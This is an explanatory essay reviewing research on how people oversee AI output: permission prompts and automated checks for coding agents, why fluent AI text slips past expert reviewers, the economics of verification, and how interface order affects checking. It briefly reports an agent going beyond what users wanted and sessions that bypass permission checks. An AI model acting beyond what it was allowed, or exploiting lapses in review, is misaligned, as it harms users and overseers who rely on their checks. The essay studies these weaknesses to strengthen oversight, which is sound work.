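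The permission prompts provide more direct evidence about care. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands are harmless and a user who read every prompt might approve just as many. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They were evidently willing to disagree about the overall approach, which they had opinions about and did not have to judge dozens of times a day.

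Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was introducing to replace most of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

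The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have clicked through prompts more freely than developers would on their own computers. The decline over time comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its own product. But even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half.

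If permission prompts protect people this poorly, experienced users lose little by switching them off, and moving to monitoring looks more like good sense than declining care. This argument is stronger when an automated check replaces the prompts, as it has by default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed all permission checks. And in earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

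Permission prompts and auto mode mainly guard against harmful actions, such as deleting files, rather than faulty code. One developer might let an agent work freely for an hour and then read every line it wrote, while another might approve each command and never read the result. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions don't show which of them read the code. Monitoring an agent loosely is much easier to defend if someone reviews the finished change, but at the company that doubled its output, a growing share of finished changes had no human review.

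## Why does fluent AI output pass an expert's review?

A reviewer who can't read everything closely has to decide where to look harder, and she often decides by how the work looks. Clumsy wording, gaps in the reasoning, a hesitant sentence or odd formatting make her slow down. One explanation of why experts miss AI errors is that these signs are useful in people's work but not in a model's. The argument has four steps:

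1. Experts use surface signs to choose which passages to check.
2. In people's work, these signs often accompany weak understanding, so checking the rough passages finds many of the errors.
3. A language model can produce polished prose and a precise citation whether or not the content is true.
4. An expert who keeps using the same signs will therefore check the wrong passages, or none.

All four steps are plausible, but much of the evidence for them comes from students and lay people.

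### What surface signs reveal about a human writer

Specific detail is one sign that does reveal something about how much a writer knows. For *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) first had 100 people describe pictures on subjects such as basketball and famous authors, and answer 30 trivia questions on each subject. People who got more than 90% of the questions right included about three times as many specific details as people who got fewer than half right, but did not reliably write more words.

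Another 160 people compared descriptions by two writers and guessed which writer had scored higher. They were right 65% of the time when they saw one description from each writer, and 74% when they saw twelve. That 74% is a good result, because even knowing the writers' scores on half of the questions would predict the better scorer on the other half only 79% of the time.

Detail worked as a sign of knowledge partly because only about 14% of the specific details were false. But readers who knew little about a subject gave writers credit for false details too. If a writer called Stephen King the author of *Jurassic Park*, these readers tended to think she knew more about authors. Only readers who knew the subject well discounted the false details.

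A fabricated citation can get past a reviewer because of the same habit. It includes the parties' names, a volume and a page number, and in a brief written by a person, that much detail usually means the writer looked up the decision.

### A worked example with memos

Suppose that one legal memo in ten is flawed, whether a junior lawyer or an AI wrote it. The junior's memos look clean 40% of the time when they are flawed and 90% when they are sound. The AI's memos look clean 90% of the time, whether they are flawed or sound. These numbers are made up for illustration.

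Bayes' rule gives the chance that a clean-looking memo is flawed. For the junior's memo, it is (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85, or about 4.7%. For the AI's memo, it is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.90, or 10%. Both started with a 10% chance of being flawed, so a clean presentation more than halves that chance for the junior's memo but does not change it for the AI's.

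| Per 100 memos | Junior | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Look clean | 85 | 90 |
| Look clean but are flawed | 4 | 9 |
| Look rough | 15 | 10 |
| Look rough and are flawed | 6 | 1 |

A partner who checks only the rough-looking memos would read 15 of the junior's and could find six of the ten flawed ones. She would read ten of the AI's memos and find one flawed one, which is no better than picking ten at random. If she also assumed that the AI's clean-looking memos were as safe as the junior's, she would expect about four of the other 90 to be flawed, when nine are.

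The AI in this example makes no more mistakes than the junior, but the partner misses more of them because she can no longer tell where to look. A more accurate model could make up for this. If fewer than about one in 21 of its memos were flawed, its clean-looking memos would be at least as safe as the junior's, although their appearance still wouldn't help her find the flawed ones.

Real AI output may show some signs of error. If flawed AI memos looked clean 80% of the time instead of 90%, the chance that a clean-looking memo is flawed would fall from 10% to 9%.

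### Why easy reading feels like truth

Even an expert who knows that an AI wrote the memo may find it difficult to stop giving it credit for its polish. Research on fluency, which is how easily people can read and understand something, suggests a reason for this.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe a classic 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants heard forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and rated how likely each was to be true. In a later session they heard twenty of them again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

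In 1992, Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement in a male voice was true and every statement in a female voice was false, or the reverse. Participants later judged statements from the "false" voice to be true more often than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten the warning but still found the statements familiar.

Other experiments changed how easy a statement was to read without repeating it. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, a 1999 study by Reber and Schwarz, 229 undergraduates judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They called more statements true when the text colour stood out against the background, though the difference was small. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people thought an aphorism was truer when it rhymed, so they judged "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather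 flock conjointly".

The usual explanation is that people notice when a statement is easy to take in, but not why. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Ease can therefore reflect real merit, but people respond the same way when it comes only from repetition. Coherence can mislead an expert reading AI output, because a model can write a coherent argument for a false conclusion.

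Knowing the subject doesn't fully prevent the effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), repetition made false statements more believable even to participants who knew better. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a modest effect of a little over a third of a standard deviation, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. They also note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Repetition should therefore be more likely to mislead an expert about a false but plausible dose or legal holding than about a claim anyone in her field would find absurd.

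Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on fluency is often reasonable. In their analysis, true and false statements become equally easy to process once a person has encountered them, so the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those she has encountered. The same reasoning applies to the AI memos in the example. An expert who accepts polished output from a model that is right nine times out of ten will be right equally often, but the polish won't help her identify the errors.

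People can also learn to associate fluency with falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach in which all the easy-to-read statements shown during training were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Participants then judged new statements to be true more often when they were hard to read. Experts who regularly find out which AI answers were wrong might similarly unlearn their trust in polish. But they would have to learn to ignore polish in AI text while still treating it as a useful sign in a colleague's draft. They would also have to know which text came from an AI, and several of the lawyers who filed invented citations apparently did not.

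### What readers infer from a model's explanation

These experiments used single sentences written by people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether readers can tell from a language model's explanation if its answer is right, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). The study was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants, lay people recruited online, read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

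A model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users normally don't see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues used them to measure the model's confidence and compared them with participants' estimates of how likely its answers were to be right. Their "calibration gap" is the difference in how closely the two match the model's actual accuracy, and their "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

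Discrimination is how often a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, while people who read the standard explanations scored only 59–60%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached readers through the text.

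Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50–63% correctly, probably fewer than participants expected. The selection doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model wrote "I am not sure", their confidence fell, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when such wording matched the model's internal confidence. But their own answers were no more accurate, because they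 didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An expert who received the same signal could look the answer up or work it out.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has committed to an answer may also produce whatever text best fits it. Asking a model how sure it is may not solve the problem. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which four language models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions.

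Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not detectably better at judging the answers. Because these were self-ratings, the result is weak evidence about people with real expertise.

### When the reader has medical training

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 short cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible treatments, according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's explanation. GPT-4o's recommendations were right in about 73% of cases.

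| Average points on the correct treatment, after advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| AI wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| AI right, student's first choice wrong | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7 | 21.3 |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, they raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. They did the most harm to students who had first chosen the correct treatment and then read an argument for a different one.

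Khanna and colleagues attribute this to a model's explanations being equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong. They assumed this in their mathematical model and did not measure it. Some of their results suggest that students could tell the difference a little. They calculated how accurate a student would have to think the AI was to move her points as far as she did. With explanations, the figure was 88% when the AI was right and 79% when it was wrong. Without explanations, it was 84% and 76%. Both groups gave more weight to right advice, by a similar margin, so explanations mainly made students rely more on all advice, right or wrong.

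The wrong recommendation also swayed students when it came without an explanation. Those who had first chosen the correct treatment then left an average of only 35.7 points on it. Adding an explanation lowered that average by another 14.4 points.

It was reasonable for these students to rely on the AI, because it was better than the average student. They had answered 61.7% of similar questions correctly in a preliminary test. A doctor who prescribes these drugs every week would have less reason to defer to the AI.

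### At the edge of expertise

Even experienced professionals do some of their work at the edge of what they know. An employment lawyer reviewing a memo about a dismissal may come to a paragraph on how to tax the settlement. She knows the vocabulary and has seen many such paragraphs, so it reads easily, but she couldn't say whether the threshold in it is current. She may not think to ask someone else, as she would if the memo discussed drug doses.

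Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, call this problem "Professional Domain Drift". They argue that safeguards often depend on people noticing when they are beyond their expertise, which is hard in a neighbouring field that feels familiar. Their experiment tested whether models would adjust their warnings to a profile of the user's strengths and weaknesses. It did not measure what professionals do, so the drift is plausible but not established.

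People have some sense of which subjects they know well. In the study by Bower and colleagues, participants scored 73% on subjects they had chosen as their strongest and 57% on subjects assigned at random. But choosing between basketball and biology is much easier than noticing that one paragraph of a memo has moved from employment law into tax.

General practitioners routinely work near the limits of their expertise, because patients bring them problems from every branch of medicine. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who were training in general practice. Seven thought that the breadth of the field, or the lack of a colleague to ask, made AI more useful but also more tempting to accept without question. Seven mentioned the danger of accepting plausible answers uncritically, and three of them admitted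 that AI had strongly influenced them.

Most of the doctors had caught an AI inventing or contradicting something. One explained that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". The doctors could describe only the mistakes they had noticed, so the interviews can't show how many they missed.

Khanna and colleagues also found that an explanation of wrong advice cut the points on the correct treatment from 22.4 to 10.0 among students whose first choices were better than average but who were less confident than average. This was the largest loss of any group, which suggests that the readers most at risk may be those who have good judgment but doubt it. The estimate is imprecise, though, and comes from an exploratory analysis.

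### Do experienced readers resist fluent errors?

People who read to check seem harder to mislead with fluency alone. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition depended on what people were doing when they first saw a statement, and recommend asking people to judge its truth straight away. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy. A conscientious reviewer should therefore do better than a student rating trivia. But a partner may first read a memo for structure and tone, so its claims are already familiar when she checks whether they are true.

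The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study also stayed about as accurate when they read a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, though their accuracy was already too low to fall much. In Bower's study, the readers who knew the subject were the ones who discounted false details. Together, these findings suggest that fluency is most dangerous on points beyond the reader's own knowledge.

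People also follow wrong advice that contains no prose, which is a more serious problem for the argument. The radiologists who misgraded mammograms saw only a suggested category. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an image-classification experiment in which the guidance was right only half the time. Participants with positive attitudes to AI did worse than sceptical ones when they believed the guidance came from an AI, but not when they believed it came from people. Trust in the source can evidently mislead people even without polished writing. Fluency may make this worse, as the explanations did for the medical students, but it can't be the whole cause.

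The evidence on practising experts is weakest on whether they check a passage less because it reads well. The closest result comes from academic peer review, where work by Goldberg and colleagues, cited by Steyvers and colleagues, found that people were more persuaded by longer reviews even when the extra length added no information. But that result is about length, and about how people rated a review, not whether they checked it. Most of the other experiments on fluency and explanations used students or lay people. Xu's study used practising doctors but scored their diagnoses, not what they checked, and the German doctors described their own habits.

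Court records show that well-formed false citations got past lawyers, but many of those lawyers hadn't looked at the citations at all, so it is hard to say whether good formatting deceived them. None of these studies tested this directly, by giving practising lawyers or doctors the same error in a polished draft and a rough one and counting how many caught it in each.

Fluency matters only when a reviewer is choosing what to check. A lawyer who looks up every citation will find the invented ones however well the brief reads, but she will also spend time looking up the real ones.

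## When is skipping a check a reasonable choice?

Looking up a genuine citation in an AI-drafted brief takes a lawyer time and doesn't change the brief. Most checks of a reliable tool's output find no error, so an expert who skips some of them may be using her time well. That depends on how much harm an error would do, how often the tool is wrong, and whether her check would find the mistake.

### When a check pays for itself

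A check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $50 of a lawyer's time and catches 90% of errors, and the AI is wrong in 2% of its outputs. The check has a 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% chance of preventing a loss, so it is worth doing if an error would cost more than $50 / 0.018, or about $2,800. A lawyer who believes the error rate is 0.1% would check only if an error would cost more than $50 / 0.0009, or about $55,600. If an error would cost $20,000, she skips the check because she expects it to prevent $18 in losses on average, when it would prevent $360. Skipping would be reasonable if her estimate of the error rate were right, but it is twenty times too low.

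She can also use the formula to decide when to stop checking. After an output passes the first check, the chance that it still contains an error is about 0.2%. A second check of the same cost and quality is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than roughly $27,000. The cost of a check includes the value of other work she could have done in that time, so it rises when work piles up, as it did for the code reviewers whose load doubled.

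Lawyers have little evidence for estimating these numbers. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that they need to know how often AI tools fail at legal tasks, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to detect, and that no body of evidence covers all three. Without it, lawyers have little basis for the lighter checking that the American Bar Association's opinion permits for tested tools. Williams cites a study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. At 17%, the $50 check would be worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $330. That study is at least two years old, and current tools may do better. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT, so a lawyer can't assume that each new model needs less checking.

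### When someone else bears the loss

So far the lawyer has weighed her own time against her own loss, but most of the loss usually falls on a client or patient. If she would bear only a tenth of it, through lost business or a malpractice claim, the check has to prevent a loss ten times as large to be worth her time as it would if she bore all of it.

| Chance of an error | Smallest loss that justifies the check if she bears all of it | If she bears a tenth |
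|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,800 | $27,800 |
| 0.1% | $55,600 | $555,600 |

In the example of the $20,000 error, at the true rate of 2%, the check saves $360 on average, but only $36 of that is hers. Skipping it saves her the $50 cost of checking, so she gains $14 while her client loses $324. The choice makes sense for her but is bad for the client, which is one reason professions impose a duty to check instead of leaving it to each member's judgement. Her incentive also depends on billing, because a lawyer who charges by the hour can pass the $50 on to the client, while one who works for a fixed fee pays it herself.

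Penalties can give professionals more reason to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damaged reputations make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. This is probably true of many lawyers, but hundreds have still been caught filing false citations. Fines alone may not be enough. The Delaware lawyer in *Leiske* had to pay $2,500. At a 2% error rate, a fine of that size would average $50 per skipped check even if courts caught every error, which is no more than the cost of a $50 check. The rest of the incentive has to come from the risk to a lawyer's reputation.

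A person who lets an error through loses nothing if nobody looks for errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI output mainly because no one paid attention to the errors. Those workers weren't professionals who sign their work, as lawyers sign court filings, but a doctor is in a similar position when a missed diagnosis comes to light years later at another hospital.

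### What fifty clean checks show

When a tool has no published error rate, most experts judge it by their own experience. If a lawyer checks 50 outputs and finds no errors, that hardly rules out an error rate of 2%, because at that rate she would still have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding none.

To see which error rates 50 clean checks do rule out, the lawyer can find the rate at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.8%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains a shortcut called the rule of three, which medical researchers use when they have seen no side effects in a trial. They divide three by the number of cases, which gives 6% for 50 checks. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the lawyer would need about 3,000 clean checks.

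Her best guess should be lower than the upper bound. If she started by assuming every error rate was equally likely, her average estimate after 50 clean checks would be 1 in 52, or 1.9%. She could reasonably start from a more favourable view if someone had tested the tool well on the same task.

The lawyer's checks also have to be good. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If her checks catch 90% of errors, the upper bound rises to about 6.5%. If she only confirmed that the cited cases exist, she has learned nothing about whether the tool describes them correctly.

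A clean record also doesn't carry over easily to new work. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents, then uses it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The jobs may look alike to her, but the tool can be good at one and bad at the other. Developers also change their models, sometimes without changing the name. Fifty citations on a single point of law are not 50 independent tests, because that point may be unusually easy for the tool.

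If the lawyer accepts another 450 outputs without checking them, she still has evidence from only the first 50. The others are evidence only if she would have noticed their errors without a check, as she would notice a crash. Errors such as a misdescribed precedent often go unnoticed, and she could easily remember all 450 outputs as successes. Even visible outcomes can be misleading, as they were for the physicians who let an AI's labels decide whom to treat.

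In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who learn this way as they repeatedly choose to work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn how good the answer was only if they verify it, and otherwise get a weaker and more favorable impression. When Biswas also made unchecked use more attractive to users who saw their peers doing it, overreliance, measured from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The simulation assumes, rather than tests, that people learn and copy each other like this, but it shows how a whole office could stop checking without anyone having found out that the tool was reliable.

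A few random checks would break the habit cheaply. Checking 100 outputs at $50 each costs $5,000. If the true error rate were 2%, the lawyer would have an 84% chance of catching at least one error, compared with about 9% if the rate were 0.1%. Catching one would be a strong reason to stop believing the lower figure. If she plans to use the tool thousands of times, these checks can be worth making even when skipping is the better choice under the formula for a single output.

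### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but the formula treats the chance of catching one as fixed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the images the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

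The laboratory readers knew they were taking part in a study, so rarity was not the only difference. But experiments that change only the frequency of targets usually also find more misses when targets are rare. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is an exception. It found no increase in misses, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

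*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, but it found no reliable change in how well they can tell targets from everything else. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. On this account, a reviewer may notice something odd and let it pass because odd things have nearly always turned out to be harmless.

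A more accurate tool can be much safer overall even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 12% of errors from a tool that is wrong half the time, and 30% from one that is wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 outputs, she lets through 60 errors from the first tool and three from the second. But it would be a mistake to test her on a batch full of planted errors and expect her to catch the same share in her daily work, where errors are rarer.

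It's less clear how far this applies to text or code, because none of these experiments asked people to find a flaw in an argument or a program. But the effect does extend beyond searching for objects in images. In *You shall not pass*, people compared faces with identity documents and made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches. Reading a long draft for anything that looks wrong seems similar enough to these tasks for the effect to occur there too. It is less likely when looking up a citation, since the case is either in the database or not. Judging whether a paraphrase is too loose falls somewhere in between.

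Rarity can even have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people started putting more doubtful items in it. A code reviewer who rarely sees a serious bug might start objecting to trivial ones.

### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Lawyers have also debated the effort of checking for whole jobs, as well as for single outputs. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025), who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI correspondingly increases the need to verify its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He calls this a hypothesis in a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). He reasons that the more lawyers trust AI, the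 more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. He applies the argument to research, drafting and document review.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of research that would normally take a lawyer ten hours. An AI does the work and returns 25 citations. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more at about 20 minutes per case.

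A lawyer has to read the cases she cites whether she or an AI found them. If the reading takes eight hours either way, the AI saves her up to two hours of searching and drafting, minus the time she spends chasing cases that don't exist or don't fit.

A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, makes the related point that lawyers already have to verify juniors' memos and experts' reports. It also criticizes Yuvaraj for having no data on how long the checks take and for neglecting lawyers who never go to court, for whom a rough first draft can save significant time. But it also says that many litigators rely on cases they haven't read and copy citations from old briefs. For them, proper verification would be extra work that could easily take more time than the AI saves.

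Much of the disagreement is therefore about which working habits to compare AI use with, and neither side has timed lawyers at work. A lawyer who always read the cases she cited saves the time she used to spend finding them. One who never read them saves a lot of time if she continues to skip the reading, but may lose time if she starts.

The reply is right that tasks differ. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) supports Yuvaraj's position but also says that checking is light for low-stakes work and heavy for core legal work. A lawyer can compare a quotation with its source in a minute. Software can do some of this checking, but the best system in *Who Checks the Citations?* scored only 68.8% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Misdescribed cases were the hardest to detect.

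Omissions take the most work to check. Williams points out that nothing in a draft shows that it has left out a controlling precedent, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find out. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest here, because the only adequate check takes about as much work as the AI was supposed to save. It is weak as a general law. He gives a good reason to check important work more carefully, but doesn't explain why the effort of checking should rise in step with the time saved. A lawyer can also divide up a job, as Williams suggests, and use AI only for the parts she can check with little effort.

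### Unable to check, or not motivated?

If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, rewarding them for correct answers should make them check more. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this as part of three experiments on what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their 1,372 participants solved short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

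Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

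In the third experiment, some of the 450 people recruited online could earn 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
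| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers and slightly raised the rate at which they accepted right ones. Shaw and Nave didn't observe checking directly, but the simplest explanation is that more people worked through the puzzles themselves.

The figures also roughly separate ability from motivation. Participants without payment or feedback solved about 31 of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. With both, they solved about 46, so they had been able to solve about 15 more all along. Without the chatbot they solved 64, which suggests that its wrong answers still kept them from solving another 19 or so, even when they had a reason to be careful. The remaining 36 seem to have been too hard for them, at least for a payment of 20 cents. These estimates are loose because each participant attempted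 only one puzzle without the chatbot.

Payment and feedback also did not make the chatbot's errors less harmful, although people got better at the puzzles generally. Compared with working alone, seeing a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them, but the difference between those figures could be due to chance.

The participants were not experts, and they had little at stake. A lawyer checking a citation has far more to lose and knows how to check it, so motivation may explain more of her lapses than inability does. At the edge of her field, inability could explain more. Shaw and Nave also combined two remedies that change different parts of the formula. Payment raises what an error costs the person who makes it, while feedback corrects their belief about how often the AI is wrong.

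Feedback could work differently with a reliable tool. Shaw and Nave's participants soon had reason to notice that the chatbot was often wrong, but an expert whose tool fails once in a thousand outputs would learn, nearly every time, that accepting the output was right. In visual search, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made people even less willing to report rare targets. Rewards aimed at rare cases may be more useful. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A firm might therefore get more from rewarding staff for each error they find than from paying them for correct decisions, most of which would mean accepting good output.

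## How do interface design and the order of work change what gets checked?

An employer can also change how much people check by changing the interface they use. Placing the source next to the AI's answer makes checking easier. Hiding the answer until the expert has recorded her own makes it harder for her to skip thinking about the problem. These designs also have drawbacks, usually that they take extra time or lead people to reject good advice.

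### Who answers first

An expert who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she commits to her own answer first, she can compare the two, but she may also defend hers against good advice from the AI.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had 160 trainee teachers in China choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of them judged each scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, and half saw the recommendation first. In six scenarios, the recommendation contained a planted error in professional-sounding prose. When the recommendation was wrong, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, compared with those who saw the recommendation first. When it was right,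 they had 0.82 times the odds. This second difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval (0.60 to 1.13) does not rule out a real reduction.

A trial with practising doctors found no such advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), 70 US physicians received up to six written cases and an AI assistant built on GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

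| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI first (27 physicians) | 85% |
| Physician first, final answers (43 physicians) | 82% |
| The same 43 physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. The trial had no separate group without AI, so some of the other group's improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at each case twice.

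This result is compatible with Yan's, because deferring to an AI does harm only when the AI is wrong. Nobody planted errors in the physicians' trial, and the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians. A physician who copied all its answers would have done about as well as either group. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive when its answer comes first, and Xu's dermatology study also suggested this.

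Whether professionals should answer before or after seeing the AI's answer can depend on how accurate the AI is. In a hypothetical example, physicians who see the AI's answer first are right in 95% of cases where the AI is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong. Physicians who answer first are right in 92% and 40% of those cases, respectively.

| AI's accuracy | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
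| 80% | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 86.8% |

Showing the AI's answer first and showing it later give equal average scores when the AI is right about 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than that, showing its answer first gives better average scores, even though 80 of every 100 AI errors get through, compared with 60 when the answer is shown later. In that case, a hospital that compared only average scores would choose the order that catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

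People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still accept most of it when it's correct. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of them, correctly in 379, and kept their own answer in the other 104, correctly in 33. These counts imply that they accepted at least 84% of the correct advice and at most a third of the wrong advice. Professors kept their own answer more often than residents did, but were right in only 11 of those 26 cases. The study had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis first, so it can't show whether the order made the clinicians this selective.

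The order of work may also matter to patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, unless the doctors had reached their own view first.

### Keeping the second opinion independent

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Some of the AI's agreement therefore just repeated the physician's own input, which a physician could easily mistake for confirmation.

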